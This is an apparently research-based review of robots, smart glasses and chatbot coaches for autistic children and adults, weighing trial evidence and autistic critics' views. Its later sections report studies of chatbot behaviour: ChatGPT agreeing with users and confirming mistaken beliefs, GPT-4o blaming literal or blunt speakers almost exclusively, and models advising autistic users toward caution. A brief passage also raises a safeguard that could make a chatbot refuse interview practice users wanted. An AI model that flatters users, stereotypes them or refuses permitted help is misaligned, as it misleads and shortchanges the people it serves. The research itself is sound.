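*Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation* (Chung, Sin and Chow, 2025) fills one of the gaps by comparing a robot programme with both a human therapist and a control group. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* that the robot group improved more in communication and social interaction than either of the others. This is better evidence that something in the robot sessions helps, but it conflicts with David and colleagues' finding that a robot and a therapist do equally well. Chung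 and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards to see whether the gains lasted, and they recommend that future studies do so.

### From the robot to other people

Looking at a robot may not lead a child to look more at people. In *Using a socially assistive robot to improve attention in children* (2026), a carefully controlled study of four children with significant difficulties, the children made longer and more frequent eye contact with the robot than with their human instructor. All four preferred the robot's sessions, which is a good reason to use a robot if the aim is to make lessons pleasant. If the aim is for the children to look at people, their greater eye contact with the robot could be a bad sign as easily as a good one.

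In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 autistic children in China, aged five to nine, whose families already owned Qrobot, a talking desktop robot shaped like a penguin. Qrobot is a consumer product that tells stories, answers questions and runs quizzes, including some picture games about feelings. Half the families kept using it as they liked, while the other half put it out of sight and reach for eight weeks.

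The children who kept the penguin became less anxious. Those who lost it improved more in social motivation and empathy, according to their guardians, and on a test of inferring feelings from photographs of eyes. In interviews, guardians of the children without the robot said the children turned more towards other people, while those who kept it tended to focus on the robot.

This does not prove that the robot held children back. Eleven of the 18 guardians who completed the study without the robot said they had spent more time on shared activities such as reading and playing outdoors, and nine said their child had used tablets or television more. The gains may have come from the extra time with adults, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the ratings came from guardians who knew whether the robot was in the house, and nobody recorded how long the children who had the robot spent with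 it.

Still, the study is unusual in examining what happens when the device is absent, which is when a child would need any skill it had taught. It also measured anxiety using both the children's and their guardians' answers, and families could pause if losing the robot caused lasting distress. It did not measure masking. Meng and colleagues recommend designing robots to direct the child toward other people and to withdraw gradually. A robot might, for example, end a story by suggesting that the child tell it to a parent.

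Even with these results, parents still have to decide whether social skill or calm matters more for their child, and more data can't settle that. Meng and colleagues judge success mainly by the child's social skill with people and treat the child's calm as a benefit to preserve. A child who finds most of the day frightening might care more about being calm.

Robots can also stop working without any plan for weaning the child off them. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) recommends Sara Harrison's *MIT Technology Review* article about neurodivergent children whose companion robots stop working. If a therapy depends on a company's servers, it can end when the company closes, and the child may lose a friend.

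In a review of the wider field, Ramnauth and colleagues find that robots can draw out engagement and new social behaviours in sessions, but they are more cautious about whether the benefits last and carry over to other settings. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026) reviews 24 randomised trials published between 2019 and 2026. It reports gains in attention, memory, emotional regulation and social skills, and concludes that AI can effectively support conventional treatment.

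That conclusion covers autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, dyslexia, dyscalculia and cognitive impairment, and technologies from chatbots to adaptive tutoring programs. Mitsea and colleagues group these conditions because they share some difficulties, but warn that the effects may differ between diagnoses. A program's success in teaching arithmetic to a child with dyscalculia is no reason to expect that glasses will help an autistic child make friends. They say the trials differ too much in design to generalise from, and call for larger and longer ones.

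### Who chose the goal?

Naba Rizvi, an autistic computer scientist, led a review of 142 papers on robots for autistic people. Nearly 90% of the researchers had not asked autistic people whether they needed the technology, according to UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting It Wrong*. Rizvi's summary, *Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Inclusion?*, argues that seeing autism as a disorder contributes to the marginalisation of autistic people, and that robotics research leaves out other ways of understanding it.

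Hundt, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots*, reviewed existing reviews of autism robots and compared the field's aims with what autistic people want researchers to study. According to the project's website, *Love Joy + Autism Robots*, the main line of research, on interventions and treatments, ranked 24th out of 25 among autistic people's priorities. Such rankings come from people who can answer a survey, and parents of a child who does not speak might rank treatment much higher. But the robots in most of these trials teach children who can follow instructions and play structured games, and some of these children will grow up to be like the adults who ranked treatment so low.

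*A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* describes early design sessions for the glasses in which autistic children and their parents worked on storyboards and rough prototypes, and children came up with the name Superpower Glass. This kind of consultation improves a device, but it doesn't answer Rizvi's question of whether the children needed it. By the time a child is choosing between designs for an emotion display, adults have already decided that the child should practise reading emotions.

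Rizvi sees a similar problem in AI training data. In Disability Scoop's *Why Robots Are Not Effective Autism Support Tools*, she says developers who ask three people whether a sentence is ableist assume the majority is right. Facial expression labels often come from the same kind of vote. If most voters are not autistic, a classifier trained on their labels teaches autistic children how non-autistic people read faces, and may also misread an autistic parent's face.

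Roderick (2024) argues in *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling* that researchers present their robots as compensating for autistic children's supposed deficits in sociability. Milton's double empathy problem suggests that this framing overlooks non-autistic people's difficulty understanding autistic people. In the glasses makers' example, the mother could also learn why an unsorted pile of forks bothers her son, but the glasses give feedback only to him.

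*The Trouble With "Social Coaching" Tech for Autism*, an essay by the autistic writer M. Kelter, describes what this kind of training can feel like. It responds to plans for a watch that would analyse the emotions in a conversation. Kelter learned gestures and small-talk scripts as a teenager, and later worked with therapists who taught body language and how to make eye contact by counting. The coaching helped Kelter get through small talk and interpret some body language, and Kelter doesn't dismiss these skills. But using them took so much concentration that Kelter felt like a marionette, ended conversations exhausted and lonely, and came to feel self-hatred.

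Kelter is one person, learned from people instead of machines, and says that other autistic people may have different experiences. The essay still shows a weakness in the trials. A parent filling in the Vineland scale would probably have recorded Kelter's progress as a success, because the scale measures what a child does with other people but not how the effort affects the child. Mitsea and colleagues assume that better social skills lead to a better quality of life. Kelter's did not, and a trial that measured only social skills would not have shown this.

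Clinicians answer mainly by pointing to the shortage of help. In Stanford Children's Health's *Google Glass Helps Kids with Autism Read Facial Expressions, Stanford Study Finds*, Wall says there are too few autism practitioners and the only way around this is reliable treatment at home. He and his colleagues say that children in the United States are diagnosed between the ages of four and five on average, and that waiting lists can exceed 18 months. They believe children need to start therapy before they are eight. In HCPLive's *Study Explores Efficacy of Wearable Tech for Children with ASD*, Wall says the glasses could help children while they wait.

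The shortage is real, but it is a reason to use the glasses only if they work for children on a waiting list. The 2019 trial didn't test this, because every child in it was already receiving ABA. Wall said at the time that he hoped to study younger children who were waiting for care. He also assumes that the missing therapy is worth having. Someone who thinks ABA teaches children to hide their autism will not be reassured that a device can give more children something similar.

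Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by asking the children. Meng and colleagues read questions about anxiety aloud to 28 of their 40 participants, including every five- and six-year-old, in a neutral tone and without explaining the items. They treat the youngest children's answers with caution, but the answers were consistent enough to use. Researchers could use the same method to ask whether a child feels tired after a session with the glasses, wants to wear them again, or looks at people because it helps or because the light turns green.

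## Do chatbot social coaches help autistic teenagers and adults?

Autistic teenagers and adults are better able than four-year-olds to say whether they want social training, but they have fewer programmes to choose from, and sessions can be expensive. Several research groups have tried to fill this gap with coaches built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. One of these coaches, Noora, comes from Stanford University and was tested in a randomised trial published in 2025.

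### An exchange with Noora

Noora teaches people what to say when someone mentions good or bad news. It displays a statement, such as "My current job is too stressful," and reads it aloud. The user clicks a button to rate the statement as positive, neutral or negative, and Noora confirms or corrects the choice. The user then types or speaks a reply.

If the user replies "Well mine isn't," GPT-4, the OpenAI model that does the grading, marks the reply as lacking empathy and comments that the user may seem not to care. Noora then displays a better answer, saying sorry that the job is difficult and asking whether the speaker is looking for a new one. If the user instead writes "I'm sorry to hear that, is there anyone you could talk to?", Noora praises the reply and shows confetti.

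Koegel, Ponder and colleagues wrote or checked about 330 statements in advance and wrote the model answers themselves, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. GPT-4 generates only the verdict and the comment. Users can't choose the topic, because the researchers worried that some autistic people might come to treat an open-ended chatbot as a friend. Twenty autistic teenagers and adults tried an early version, and their feedback led to the confetti.

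Noora sometimes graded replies more strictly than a person would. Two human raters checked 300 of its judgments and agreed with 85% of them. In one case, a user responded to a statement about feeling stressed with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Noora failed the reply because "Me too" moved the attention to the user, but the raters thought it was fine. Another user, asked to suggest some relaxing music, said they loved classical music, and Noora marked the reply down for not naming any pieces or composers. People who use Noora because they are unsure what is acceptable will find it hard to tell when a judgment is wrong.

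### From 17% to 51%

The trial had 30 autistic participants aged 11 to 35, 26 of them male. All had a formal diagnosis and could hold a conversation for 20 minutes. Before the trial, each had a video call with someone trained in special education or behaviour analysis, who mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news, such as a headache or a weekend at the beach. Only people who replied appropriately to 60% of these or fewer could take part. Half then used Noora for about four weeks, with a target of ten replies a day, five days a week. The other half went on a waiting list.

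In a second call after the four weeks, which used new statements, the Noora group replied appropriately 50.94% of the time, up from 16.67%. The waitlist group went from 28.87% to 31.40%. If a call contained five statements, each reply counted for 20 percentage points, so the Noora group's average gain was one or two more sympathetic replies per call. Two people in the group went from 20% to 100%, while about a third improved only a little.

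An appropriate reply had to be relevant and either show understanding or offer comfort. In response to "I had the worst day today", the researchers accepted "Bummer" and "That stinks", but not "Uh huh" or "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal." Most English speakers would probably judge these replies similarly, but the researchers set the standard themselves and did not ask the person on the other end of the call whether the conversation had felt better.

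In 28 of the 30 final calls, the conversation partner did not know whether the participant had used Noora. An independent evaluator, who also did not know, rescored a third of the recordings and agreed with the original scores 88% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the parents' reports in the Superpower Glass trial.

The way the groups were formed is a bigger weakness. Because of a technical fault, the first ten people assigned to Noora saw some statements that did not call for empathy, and the researchers replaced these participants with ten others. The replacements appear to have been put directly into the Noora group, so most of that group may not have been randomly assigned. The Noora group also started 12 points lower, which gave it more room to improve. The paper reports an average gain of 37.67 points for the Noora group, but the group's before and after scores differ by only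 34.27. These problems probably do not explain the whole result, because the waitlist group hardly changed, but the true effect could be considerably smaller.

The researchers tested people only once after the training, so nobody knows how long the gains lasted. They did not measure friendship, employment, loneliness or masking, and they name jobs and relationships as subjects for future research. Their closest measure of wellbeing was a short questionnaire about confidence in conversation, and the results were mixed. The number of Noora users who felt very confident responding to other people's good or bad news rose from two to four out of 15. Another question was about anxiety when talking to peers, but the possible answers ranged from "very insecure" to "very confident", so the replies are hard to interpret.

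### What a waiting list cannot show

Noora's users practised sympathetic replies, but they also had a daily routine, praise, a reason to expect that they would improve, and four weeks to learn what the researchers were listening for. If they then did better than the waitlist group, which got none of these, any of them could be the reason.

An active control group gets something equally engaging that lacks the part being tested. For Noora, this might be a chatbot with the same voice, confetti and ten questions a day, but about geography. If both groups then gave more sympathetic replies, the improvement would be due to the attention or the routine.

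One participant replied appropriately to only 20% of the statements in the first video call, but got 88% right in their first 50 attempts with Noora, where the task was explicit. So they could already give a sympathetic reply when asked for one, or learned to within days. By the final call, they replied appropriately 100% of the time without being asked. Practice with Noora may have built a useful habit, or the participant may have worked out what the call was testing. A waitlist trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

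A later study tested Noora at work with three autistic hospital interns, aged 19 to 22, who started using it at different times (Dolan, 2026, *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*). Job coaches mentioned a mistake or said they felt overwhelmed, then recorded how the interns responded. One intern went from about 50% appropriate replies to between 75% and 100%, and the others also improved. The staggered starts make it less likely that the interns improved simply by settling into the job. But each intern's expectations changed on the day the training began, so the study has the same problem as the waitlist trial.

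Waitlist control groups remain common in research on social skills training, partly because they are cheap and everyone eventually gets the programme. *Bridging research and practice*, for example, used one to test a shortened group programme for autistic children and adolescents in a public hospital.

### What survives a stricter comparison

*Effectiveness of Social Skills Interventions in young people* combined 15 studies of 1,244 autistic people aged 12 to 25. The programmes improved social skills by about half a standard deviation according to observers, and slightly less according to parents. An improvement of half a standard deviation puts the average trained person ahead of about 69% of untrained people. Adolescents' knowledge of social rules improved far more, by 2.03 standard deviations, but their self-reported behaviour improved by only 0.45.

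When the researchers looked only at comparisons with active control groups, no measure showed a statistically significant benefit. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from attention, company or expectation, although the small number of trials could also have missed a modest effect of the programmes.

Trials that find no effect are also less likely to be published. Afsharnejad, Whitehorne Smith and colleagues pooled 49 trials with autistic people aged 6 to 18 in *A Systematic Review of Implicit Versus Explicit Social Skills Group Programs* (2024) and found signs of this publication bias. After they corrected for it, the programmes had no overall effect, although small gains remained in ratings by participants, parents and researchers. Programmes that taught social rules explicitly did no better or worse than those that let participants pick them up through activities.

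One recent trial did find benefits over an active control. Kang, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *A single-blind active-control randomized controlled trial of group-based social competence intervention*, assigned 55 autistic young people, aged 12 on average, to one of two groups that met for ten weekly sessions. One group did drama-based activities meant to build social skills. The other did different activities in sessions closely matched in structure, so both groups got the same amount of attention and company.

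The drama group did better on how much their peers liked them and on mutual friendships. Their brains also responded faster to faces. All three gains were still there ten weeks after the programme ended. Parents, who did not know which group their child was in, reported no difference in social skills between the groups. But how much improvement they saw was related to which group they thought their child was in.

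That last result supports the doubts about parents' reports in the Superpower Glass trial. The friendships matter more because an autistic teenager might care about them, and the waitlist trial of Noora did not measure them. Noora's users also practise alone, not with other young people as the drama group did. The drama group's result therefore shows that social training can work, but not that a chatbot can provide it.

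### Empathy or a script?

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which partly funded the research, announced the trial in *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025). In Autism Answers Back's blog post *Noora*, an autistic critic objects that the headline treats autistic people as lacking empathy, when the trial measured whether they used certain conversational signals. The critic calls training people to produce these signals on command "teaching mimicry" and argues that it leaves non-autistic people with nothing to learn. The critic accepts that the research paper discusses the double empathy problem, but points out that the idea had no effect on what the researchers measured.

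The trial's data support the complaint about the headline. Participants correctly identified whether a statement was positive, neutral or negative 93% of the time, so they usually knew whether the news was good or bad. They learned how to respond to it. Koegel and colleagues say much the same in their paper and usually refer to "verbal empathetic responses", which the headline shortened to "empathy".

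The word "mimicry" is harder to justify. Noora accepts many different replies, and non-autistic people also say "sorry to hear that" by habit. In the first call, one participant who was told about a twisted ankle said they didn't know what to say and asked, "Is that bad?" After using Noora, the same person heard about a friend's broken shoulder, said sorry and asked whether she needed surgery. The first reply may have been a sincere question about how serious the injury was, but it earned no credit. Still, many people with a twisted ankle would rather hear the second kind of reply, and someone who wants to comfort a friend may be glad to have learned it.

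Whether a phrase helps people express concern or hides who they are depends on how it feels to use and what happens when they don't use it. The trial provides little evidence on either. Of the 15 Noora users, 11 agreed that they could use the skills regularly and that the skills fitted their conversations, while two disagreed. Nobody asked them whether the new replies were tiring.

The researchers respond to critics mainly by appealing to choice. They say that many autistic people prefer accommodation to training, but that others want to improve their conversation, including 51 of the 53 people they asked. Those 53 people had responded to recruitment for a social training study, and the researchers excluded anyone who lacked interest in taking part. The figure shows that they did not impose Noora on unwilling people, but not how many autistic people want such a coach. Some participants were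 as young as 11, an age when parents have a large say in such decisions.

Ten of the 15 users enjoyed Noora, none disliked it, and 14 would recommend it. Some asked to continue after the trial. These responses are some evidence that the exercises weren't distressing, but not that they work.

Lynn Koegel, who led the research, points to the shortage and cost of therapists, as the makers of the glasses do. Noora costs far less and is available at any hour, but the trial did not compare it with a therapist, so it can't show how much a user would lose by choosing the cheaper option. Koegel is a partner in a private autism consultancy and edits the journal that published the trial, although she had no part in its handling of the paper.

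Koegel told Dolan that most social skills apps have no scientific validation and that some may be harmful. Her team is also developing Noora modules on asking questions, giving compliments and "talking the right amount". The last may be closer to masking than the empathy exercises are, because learning to talk less about a favourite subject may mean holding something back. The empathy exercises teach people to add something to a conversation, such as "I'm sorry".

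### Whose standard does the coach use?

To give feedback, a coach needs a standard for what went well. *Evaluating Relational AI Tools*, a guide by the neurodivergent group Stimpunks, argues that apps built on general language models take this standard from the average expectations of non-autistic people unless developers deliberately change it. The guide calls the result for an autistic user "automated masking with a feedback loop."

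Some newer coaches do little to avoid this. *SocialWise* (2026) describes a web-based coach that lets autistic people practise conversations with a language model and then gives feedback based on therapy documents. The documents may stop the model from inventing advice, but they also contain assumptions about what makes a good conversation. The developers present the lack of a therapist as an advantage because anyone with a browser can use the system, but it also leaves no professional to notice if the practice is making someone more anxious.

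*Large language models for autism* (Poglitsch, Reiss and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which animated characters make tactless remarks, drop hints, tell white lies or speak ironically. In one scene, a manager tells an employee who is watching a film that he is "working particularly hard today", and the player has to explain what she means. GPT-4o's scores for 21 players did not differ significantly from those given by four psychologists. That makes automatic feedback more practical, but the study tested only the grading, not whether anyone learned from the game. Only seven of the 25 people who started it said they had an autism diagnosis.

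### What autistic adults asked a training robot to do

In *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026), five autistic men aged 18 to 52 spent a 90-minute online session discussing what a training robot should do. They wanted a private rehearsal partner that would gradually withdraw its help. One said, "The robot should teach us to live without it." Benhamou, who is autistic, helped to plan the study and interpret the results.

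They also wanted it to argue with them. Several complained that current AI systems agree with everything, which teaches users to expect more success than they will have with people. They suggested a robot that could play different characters, including an 80-year-old Polish man, and hold an opinion so that they could practise standing up for themselves. Stimpunks warns that a simulation designed to disagree still relies on someone's idea of what works, and that it may hurt users who are very sensitive to rejection.

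The men's own proposal partly addresses this problem. Before each session, the user would state a goal, such as seeming reliable to an interviewer or showing romantic interest, and the robot would judge the conversation against it. The user would choose the aim, but what counts as seeming reliable would still depend on the interviewer's expectations. The men still wanted feedback on some neurotypical skills, including eye contact, tact and timing.

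They ruled out using the robot in live situations such as a date. One said a small robot whispering advice in his ear would make a bad impression. Zohar and colleagues add that a visible device would increase the burden on people who already work hard to hide their autism.

One of the men rejected feedback in the form of scores because he did not think behaviour like theirs could be measured that way, while another preferred numbers. It may be difficult to make a coach that adapts to such differences. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes earlier work in which job coaches found an AI character useful for practising social situations but had trouble adapting its replies to different autistic users.

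No women took part in the session, and the men discussed a robot that does not exist yet. Zohar and colleagues cite studies in which existing robot programmes for adults reduced anxiety about job interviews, improved interview performance and helped people handle interruptions at work. Adults may want to prepare for these tasks, and because the tasks are specific, it is easier to tell whether the training helped than with a broad aim such as better social skills.

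### Changing the instructions, or training the other side

Another approach is to limit what the chatbot may say. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) proposes a "non-conformity safeguard", an instruction that forbids a chatbot to advise autistic users to act normal, to keep it from encouraging masking. The rule could also be useful in general chatbots, which many autistic adults already ask for social advice. But if it is applied too broadly, a chatbot might refuse to provide the interview practice that the men in Zohar and colleagues' study wanted.

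Other researchers have used chatbots to coach non-autistic people instead. For *NeuroBridge*, Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025) worked with a board of autistic advisers on a simulated chat with Julia, an AI character who is direct and takes words literally. The user writes a message and the system offers three versions of it, some clearer than others. If the user sends an ambiguous one, Julia asks what it means, and the system explains the misunderstanding and suggests a better message. In other scenarios, Julia says something blunt and the user has to respond without taking offence.

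Twelve non-autistic people aged 18 to 34 tried it at a university. Afterwards, all described autism as a social difference that "needs understanding by others". Some became defensive when the feedback felt like instruction, though autistic people are expected to accept such feedback every day.

Most participants also thought the portrayal of autism was accurate, and Haroon and colleagues worry that people may accept a false portrayal just as readily. Their own example of literal understanding shows this risk. In it, an autistic person hears "Can you open the window?" as a question about ability, but the research on language described earlier suggests that autistic people often understand conventional requests like this one. A user could leave the simulation more patient with autistic people but also more likely to underestimate them.

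*NeuroWise* (2026) adds a display of the simulated autistic partner's stress, an explanation of what the partner may be experiencing, and suggestions for what to say next. Its developers report that the explanations kept non-autistic users from going back to blaming communication problems on the autistic person's deficits. This is a change in how people explain a simulated conversation, and to find out whether the training helps autistic people, researchers would have to ask them what it is like to talk to someone who has had it.

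## What happens when autistic adults use general chatbots to sound less autistic?

Autistic adults can use ChatGPT instead of a purpose-built coach, pasting in a confusing message to ask what it means or asking for a politer version of their own. Users, rather than researchers, choose what to get help with, and they can stop at any time. But a chatbot's training gives it default assumptions about what a good message sounds like and what autistic people are like, and these affect the help that users get.

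### What users post about

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what autistic people write about ChatGPT on Reddit, X and Tumblr. The researchers found 6,013 posts from January 2023 to September 2025 that contained both "ChatGPT" and a word such as "autistic" or "Asperger's". They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove posts that were off topic or not about the writer's own experience, which left 3,984. As a check, two researchers labelled 162 posts by hand and agreed almost perfectly on which were about both ChatGPT and autism. The lead researcher removed remaining posts about other people, such as "my husband is autistic", while reading.

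The lead researcher also gave relevant passages short labels, or codes, and grouped them into themes, with 239 codes for benefits and 50 for risks. The largest group of benefits, with 86 codes, was translation between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. People used ChatGPT to soften blunt drafts and pasted in messages from others to look for sarcasm or hidden meanings. One user said ChatGPT "humanized" their words so that they would "sound less like an AI".

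Other users asked ChatGPT to break a big task into steps or to put jumbled thoughts in order. One user who was overwhelmed at a public pool typed that they were autistic and needed help, and reported that it worked. Several used it to explore whether they were autistic, and one of them got a professional diagnosis a year later. While some people use ChatGPT to help them mask at work, another user found it refreshing not to have to mask with an AI, because it would not take offence at a matter-of-fact reply.

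One user describes how the second use can go wrong. The emails ChatGPT wrote got good results, so they used it more and more until they couldn't send an email without it. They felt that algorithms were dealing with people through them, and called this "the ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues call it automated masking, because software hides the person's autistic traits.

Masking with a chatbot may be easier than masking unaided, which requires people to monitor themselves constantly. But when colleagues respond well to the rewritten emails, the user may conclude that their own way of writing was inadequate. Chatbot masking also works only in writing, so a colleague who knows someone through smooth emails may be surprised when that person is blunt in a meeting.

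Users also reported that ChatGPT tends to agree with people, so it can confirm a mistaken belief about a symptom or a colleague's motives. This affects its use as a translator too, because a user who asks whether a message is manipulative may be told that it is because of how they phrased the question. Others objected to ChatGPT on moral grounds, including its environmental impact and its use of other people's work. One had stopped using it, although they could see how it helped autistic people.

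Posts like these are good evidence that a use exists and of how people describe it without an interviewer's prompting, but they can't show how common it is. The 86 codes are kinds of remark, so they don't mean that 36% of users translate messages, and the larger number of benefits doesn't mean that most users benefit. People with strong feelings about ChatGPT are probably more likely to post than occasional users who think little of it.

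Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify that the writers were autistic or rule out that AI wrote some of the posts. They expect their sample leaves out many people who don't speak or who need a lot of support. They suggest that users may lose the ability to write or plan without help, but a post can be evidence only that someone feels dependent. Researchers would have to test users over time to find out whether their skills had declined.

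### A blunt email and its rewrite

One post includes both the message a user wanted to send to a colleague, "W", and the version ChatGPT wrote. The user was waiting for W to fix something. In the blunt version, the user wrote that they had contacted W three times in the past week, that W had only said something vague about "later", and that the people who relied on the user's work were furious. ChatGPT's version begins "Hi W", includes the line "my segment is functioning correctly given the parameters it's receiving", and ends "I'll need you to take the lead on resolving it."

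The rewrite improves on the blunt version by adding that the fault is probably not in the user's part of the system and by making clear who has to act. It also gives W nothing to be offended by, so W is more likely to respond to the problem than to the tone. And the user doesn't have to spend an hour wondering how angry the message sounds.

The rewrite also removes the user's anger, which they may be glad to lose, but the parts the user quotes leave out facts too. They don't mention the three earlier messages, the vague reply or the furious customers, so W could reasonably treat the email as a first request with no particular urgency. A manager who read it later wouldn't know that W had ignored the problem for a week. The post shortens both messages, so ChatGPT may have included some of these facts in a part the user left out.

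Politeness and directness are also easier to combine than the two versions suggest. The user could have asked ChatGPT to keep every fact and remove only the insults, which might have produced something like this:

> Hi W, I've asked about this three times this week and still have no date for a fix. My customers can't work. I've checked my part and it is running correctly, so I think the problem is in yours. Can you fix it by Thursday, or tell me who can?

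This is still blunt by the standards of many offices, but it is clear and doesn't accuse W of anything that didn't happen. The user knows better than ChatGPT how W would take it, and may reasonably choose the smoother version if W's goodwill matters more than the record.

Ma and colleagues propose that chatbots add notes to autistic people's messages instead of rewriting them, for example to explain that directness signals honesty, not aggression. Recipients would then make some of the effort. But the notes would also draw attention to the user's style and might reveal that they are autistic, which many people who want a rewrite are trying to avoid.

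### Advice that autistic workers preferred

In *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), JiWoong Jang and colleagues studied autistic workers who asked both a GPT-4 chatbot and a person working with the researchers for advice about communication at work. According to *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* by Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), the workers preferred the chatbot because its answers were well structured, its tone seemed earnest and it was convenient. Privacy was another reason. Someone who asks a colleague how to handle their manager reveals that they don't know, and the colleague may remember it.

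The professionals who reviewed the chatbot's advice were less impressed. They thought it could be misleading or harmful and often seemed to assume a neurotypical point of view. Some autistic participants also complained that the chatbot jumped to wrong conclusions about them.

These judgments are compatible, because a clear, patient answer can still be bad advice. If the chatbot gives a worker neat steps for raising a complaint at a team meeting, the worker can judge whether the steps are clear, but may not know that people in this office raise complaints in private. Someone with experience of many workplaces might spot the problem. The worker's preference still matters, because advice that people are too embarrassed to ask for can't help them.

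### What a chatbot treats as a fault

A user who asks for a politer email has already decided that the draft needs work. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whom ChatGPT's GPT-4o model criticises when it isn't told who is at fault. GPT-4o wrote 300 two-line dialogues in which the second speaker is literal or blunt, and three autistic people revised them. GPT-4o then judged whether the first speaker, the second, both or neither needed to communicate better in each dialogue.

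When autism wasn't mentioned, GPT-4o picked the literal or blunt speaker in 69% to 77% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, and almost never picked the other speaker. In one dialogue, the first speaker says that a man's words "cut like a knife" and the second asks whether anyone is bleeding. GPT-4o usually blamed people who misunderstood such phrases, and sometimes accused them of sarcasm or deliberate evasion. It rarely suggested that the first speaker could have used plainer words.

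The result for blunt remarks is harder to interpret. When one character says they are thinking of taking up photography, the other replies, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up." Many autistic people would also find this unkind. GPT-4o was less critical when the blunt remark was about a shared plan, such as refusing to go to the beach because the speaker dislikes sand. Haroon and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same dialogues, so their study can't show whether GPT-4o is harsher than a typical human reader. It does show that GPT-4o's criticism goes almost entirely in one direction, and users who ask for feedback on a draft get this by default.

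*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) suggests how chatbots pick up the majority standard that Stimpunks objects to. Developers train them on people's ratings of answers, which reduces slurs but can also teach a model that the majority's style is the acceptable one. Autistic people's own writing about their lives includes frustration, dark humour and direct criticism of institutions. Models asked to write as an autistic person tend to replace these with stereotypes. The paper also warns that some of the distortion may occur whenever a model rewrites text, whoever the supposed writer is. ChatGPT would probably remove the anger from a non-autistic person's email to W as well.

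### What models say about autistic people

Chatbots also portray autistic people fairly consistently. In 2025, Sohyeon Park and colleagues had ChatGPT invent a set of characters, choose one to be autistic and rewrite that character's description. According to Haroon and colleagues' summary, the character's gender and profession influenced the choice. ChatGPT stressed that accurate representation was important, but gave the autistic characters niche interests and made them dependent on others for support. Park and colleagues call this combination of inclusive language and stereotyped content a "bias paradox". In a follow-up, *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, ChatGPT played autistic and non-autistic characters who talked to one another, and again portrayed the autistic ones as socially dependent.

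Haroon and colleagues used Park's method on 50 arguments between couples. GPT-4o wrote each argument, then chose one partner to be autistic and revised the conversation. It often made that partner misread the other's feelings, and in one case it attributed a broken laptop to an impulsive reaction to overwhelming emotion. It described the autistic partners as logical and practical, but treated these traits as a sign that they were less sensitive.

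Models also repeat false beliefs about autism. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared models with people on statements about autism, and people did better on 18 of them. The models were good at rejecting well-known medical myths but worse on myths about autistic people's emotions and social lives. This is a problem for people who consult chatbots about friendships, because they are more likely to ask about emotions and social situations than about medical claims.

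### Go out, or stay at home?

These studies concern how models describe autistic people in general. Wohn and colleagues tested whether the stereotypes affect the advice an autistic user gets. They listed 12 common stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma to match each one. In the introversion dilemma, colleagues invite the user for drinks after a long day, and the user is tired and asks whether to go. Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 for each stereotype.

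The same six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered the questions by choosing one of two options. In some versions the user mentioned being autistic, and in others they didn't. In two further versions, the user claimed to have the stereotyped trait or its opposite, for example "I am shy" or "I am outgoing", so that the researchers could check that each dilemma was sensitive to the trait. They collected about 345,000 answers in total.

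Autism made a statistically significant difference in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. It had little effect on advice about honesty or attempting a difficult problem. The four dilemmas below show the clearest pattern. The percentages combine the published counts for all six models.

| Dilemma | Cautious answer | Autism not mentioned | User says they are autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
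| Accept a social invitation when tired? | Decline | 35% | 74% |
| Choose a favourite or try something new? | Choose the favourite | 42% | 82% |
| Go on a date? | Stay at home | 34% | 46% |
| Confront someone who upset you? | Let it go | 36% | 43% |

All six models were more likely to advise against the invitation when the user disclosed being autistic. The change was largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which advised declining 15.5% of the time without the disclosure and about 74% of the time with it. Users who described themselves as introverted, shy, timid, reserved or antisocial were advised to decline 55% of the time, so disclosing autism had a larger effect than stating these traits directly.

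The user in these dilemmas was already tired and undecided, and declining was a sensible choice, so the results don't show that chatbots tell autistic users to refuse three-quarters of all invitations. The models also had to pick A or B, whereas real users can describe their situation and get a longer answer. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But only the mention of autism changed between the two columns, so the difference must come from how the models responded to it.

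Some difference in the advice may be appropriate. Many autistic people find busy bars hard work, and a friend who knew this might also suggest staying at home. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States to find out how the models handled such cases and whether autistic people agreed with the advice. Wohn, who did the interviews, is also autistic.

Participants disagreed about the advice. One was furious about a response that discouraged a user from asking someone out, because such advice "could have really negative effects on the person". Another thought the response made sense. A third appreciated caution because she did not want anyone to push her into something that would lead to burnout. Individual participants sometimes found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

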